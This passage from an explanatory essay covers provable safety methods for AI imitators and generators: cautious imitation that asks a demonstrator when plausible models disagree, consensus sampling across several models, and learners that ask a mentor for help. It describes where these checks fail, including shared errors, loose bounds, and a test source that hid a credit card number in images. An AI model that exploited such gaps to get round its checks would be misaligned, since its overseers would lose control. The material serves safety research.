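The imitator therefore can't keep asking with a probability of 10 per cent for ever, because the sum of the cubes would grow without limit, but it can still ask infinitely often at a falling rate. If θₜ is 1/√t, the sum is finite, and the imitator asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps. The cube arises because the imitator gets new information about the demonstrator only when it asks. A standard argument limits the squares of the prediction errors in the steps with new information, and the chance of asking adds a third factor of θₜ.

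The second theorem shows that the true demonstrator ever drops out of the plausible set with probability at most α/w. As long as it stays in, the imitator's probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. The KL divergence between the histories that the imitator and the demonstrator would produce grows no faster than t^(2/3), up to a constant, so the average per step approaches zero. The divergence penalises actions the demonstrator wouldn't take because the imitator comes first in it.

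A final theorem covers unlikely events. At each step, the imitator picks action a itself with probability at most p(a). With probability θₜ, it asks the demonstrator to act instead, and the demonstrator picks a with probability p(a). The total probability of a is therefore at most (1 + θₜ) p(a). Multiplying the factors (1 + θₜ) over many steps limits how much more likely any sequence of events can become than if the demonstrator always acted. This assumes that how the world and the demonstrator respond to an action doesn't depend on who chose it.

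If the demonstrator would never cause an event, the product is zero for any number of steps, so the imitator can cause the event only if the true demonstrator has dropped out of the plausible set. With w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the chance of this is at most 1 per cent over the imitator's lifetime. No earlier bound on Q limited the probability of excluded actions in this way.

### How large the constants are

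For events that the demonstrator would cause very rarely, the guarantee is much weaker. With 10 actions and the same w and α, the right-hand side of the first theorem is

10 × 10¹⁵ × 24,012 = 2.4 × 10²⁰.

The theorem would therefore allow the imitator to ask at every step for 240 billion billion steps, or about 7.6 trillion years at one step per second. In the restaurant example, the limit is even larger, at about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all 531,441 employees start with equal weight, although the imitator asked only 487 times. The theorem establishes that the asking dies down, but its limit is too loose to usefully predict when.

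The bound on unlikely events contains the same number. Write s for 2.4 × 10²⁰. From the last steps of the proof, we can work out that the bound on an event within t steps falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below

exp(−t^(2/3) s^(1/3)).

This is about e^(−6,200,000) for a single step and about e^(−620,000,000) for 1,000 steps. An event that the demonstrator would cause once in a trillion years is far too common for the theorem to limit.

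A cruder calculation gives a tighter bound in any realistic run. Since θₜ is at most 1, each step can at most double an event's probability. After one step, an event with a probability of one in a billion has a probability of at most two in a billion, provided the true demonstrator is in the plausible set. Over 20 steps the factor is at most about a million, so one in a billion becomes at most about one in 1,000. The published bound is tighter than this one only after about 7 × 10²⁰ steps.

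How often the imitator asks also limits the factor, which is at most e raised to the sum of the θₜ. If that sum never exceeds 0.1, no event becomes more than about 11 per cent more likely. But if it can reach 487, as in the restaurant example, the factor could be as large as e⁴⁸⁷.

Demonstrations collected beforehand can help by raising w. If they raise it to 0.5, α = 0.005 keeps the chance of losing the true demonstrator at 1 per cent, and the first limit falls from 2.4 × 10²⁰ to 4.8 billion. Cohen and colleagues expect this to work well when wrong models make different predictions early on. It would work badly for models that each differ from the true demonstrator in a single rare situation, such as the programs that switch after a new event, because each situation would eliminate only one of them.

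A larger difficulty is that no model of a human clerk will be exactly right. The imitator can recognise a gap in its knowledge only when plausible models make different predictions. Suppose the firm closes on Tuesdays but every available model treats all weekdays alike. The models will all predict that the clerk would offer a Tuesday appointment, so the imitator will offer one without asking. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a good approximation to the demonstrator may be enough to keep bad events unlikely, but they leave the proof to later work.

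### Approximations that can run

The full method is impractical because it has to consider far too many models, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues described finding an efficient approximation as an open problem. They see an ensemble of separately trained networks as a possible step, but hesitate to endorse it where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis about the demonstrator. Networks trained on the same record may all make the same mistake on Tuesdays.

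Text poses another problem because small disagreements accumulate from word to word. If the minimum probabilities add up to 0.9 at each word, the chance of writing 100 words without asking is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent.

A related method that does run on current models comes from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It starts with k models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which. It picks a model at random, draws an output and accepts it with a probability of

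(average of the s lowest probabilities for that output)/(average of all k probabilities).

If the algorithm rejects the output, it tries again, up to R times, and gives no answer if every attempt is rejected. With s = 1, the numerator is the minimum over all the models.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If one model gives a strange output a probability of 0.3 and the other two each give it 0.0001, the method accepts it 0.1 per cent of the time. If the three probabilities are 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, the method accepts the output 90 per cent of the time.

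The method gives any set of unsafe outputs a total probability of at most R times the average probability that the safest s models give it. If that average is one in a million and R is 10, the limit is one in 100,000. If the average is zero, the limit is also zero. The designer doesn't have to define which outputs are unsafe.

The drawback is that the method may give no answer. The overlap between two models is the sum over outputs of the lower of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the method gives no answer at most 0.9^R of the time, which is 35 per cent for R = 10 and 1.5 per cent for R = 40. Raising R makes an answer more likely, but it also raises the limit on risk in proportion.

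In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would release such a picture a third of the time. The consensus method released none, and at R = 4 it answered every prompt. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12 per cent. The hidden-message source was also deliberately simple, and its outputs had a probability of one under its own model, which made them easy to catch.

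The safe models in this method correspond to the plausible demonstrators, but the method has no procedure for finding safe models. Kalai and colleagues warn that even safe language models may overlap very little on long texts, and that risk accumulates with repeated use. Overlap is probably larger for short, tightly specified answers. Kalai and colleagues also expect the method to work better against a flaw planted in one model than against prompts that mislead many models at once. Imitators trained on the same demonstrations may similarly share errors.

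A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes a method that answers every request. If all R attempts fail, the method returns one of the rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. That may suit a service that must always respond, but it removes the point at which a cautious imitator would hand the decision back to the demonstrator.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how often such a handover is necessary. They score a learner by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so a 99.99 per cent chance in every round gives a score of only 37 per cent after 10,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either ask a mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that ordinary online learning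 can handle, they give an algorithm that asks at a rate falling to zero and becomes nearly as safe as the mentor.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to tasks where an action can permanently change which options remain. The learner asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on advice the mentor gave in similar ones. The designer must therefore choose a measure of similarity that treats a stopped blade and a turning blade as different situations.
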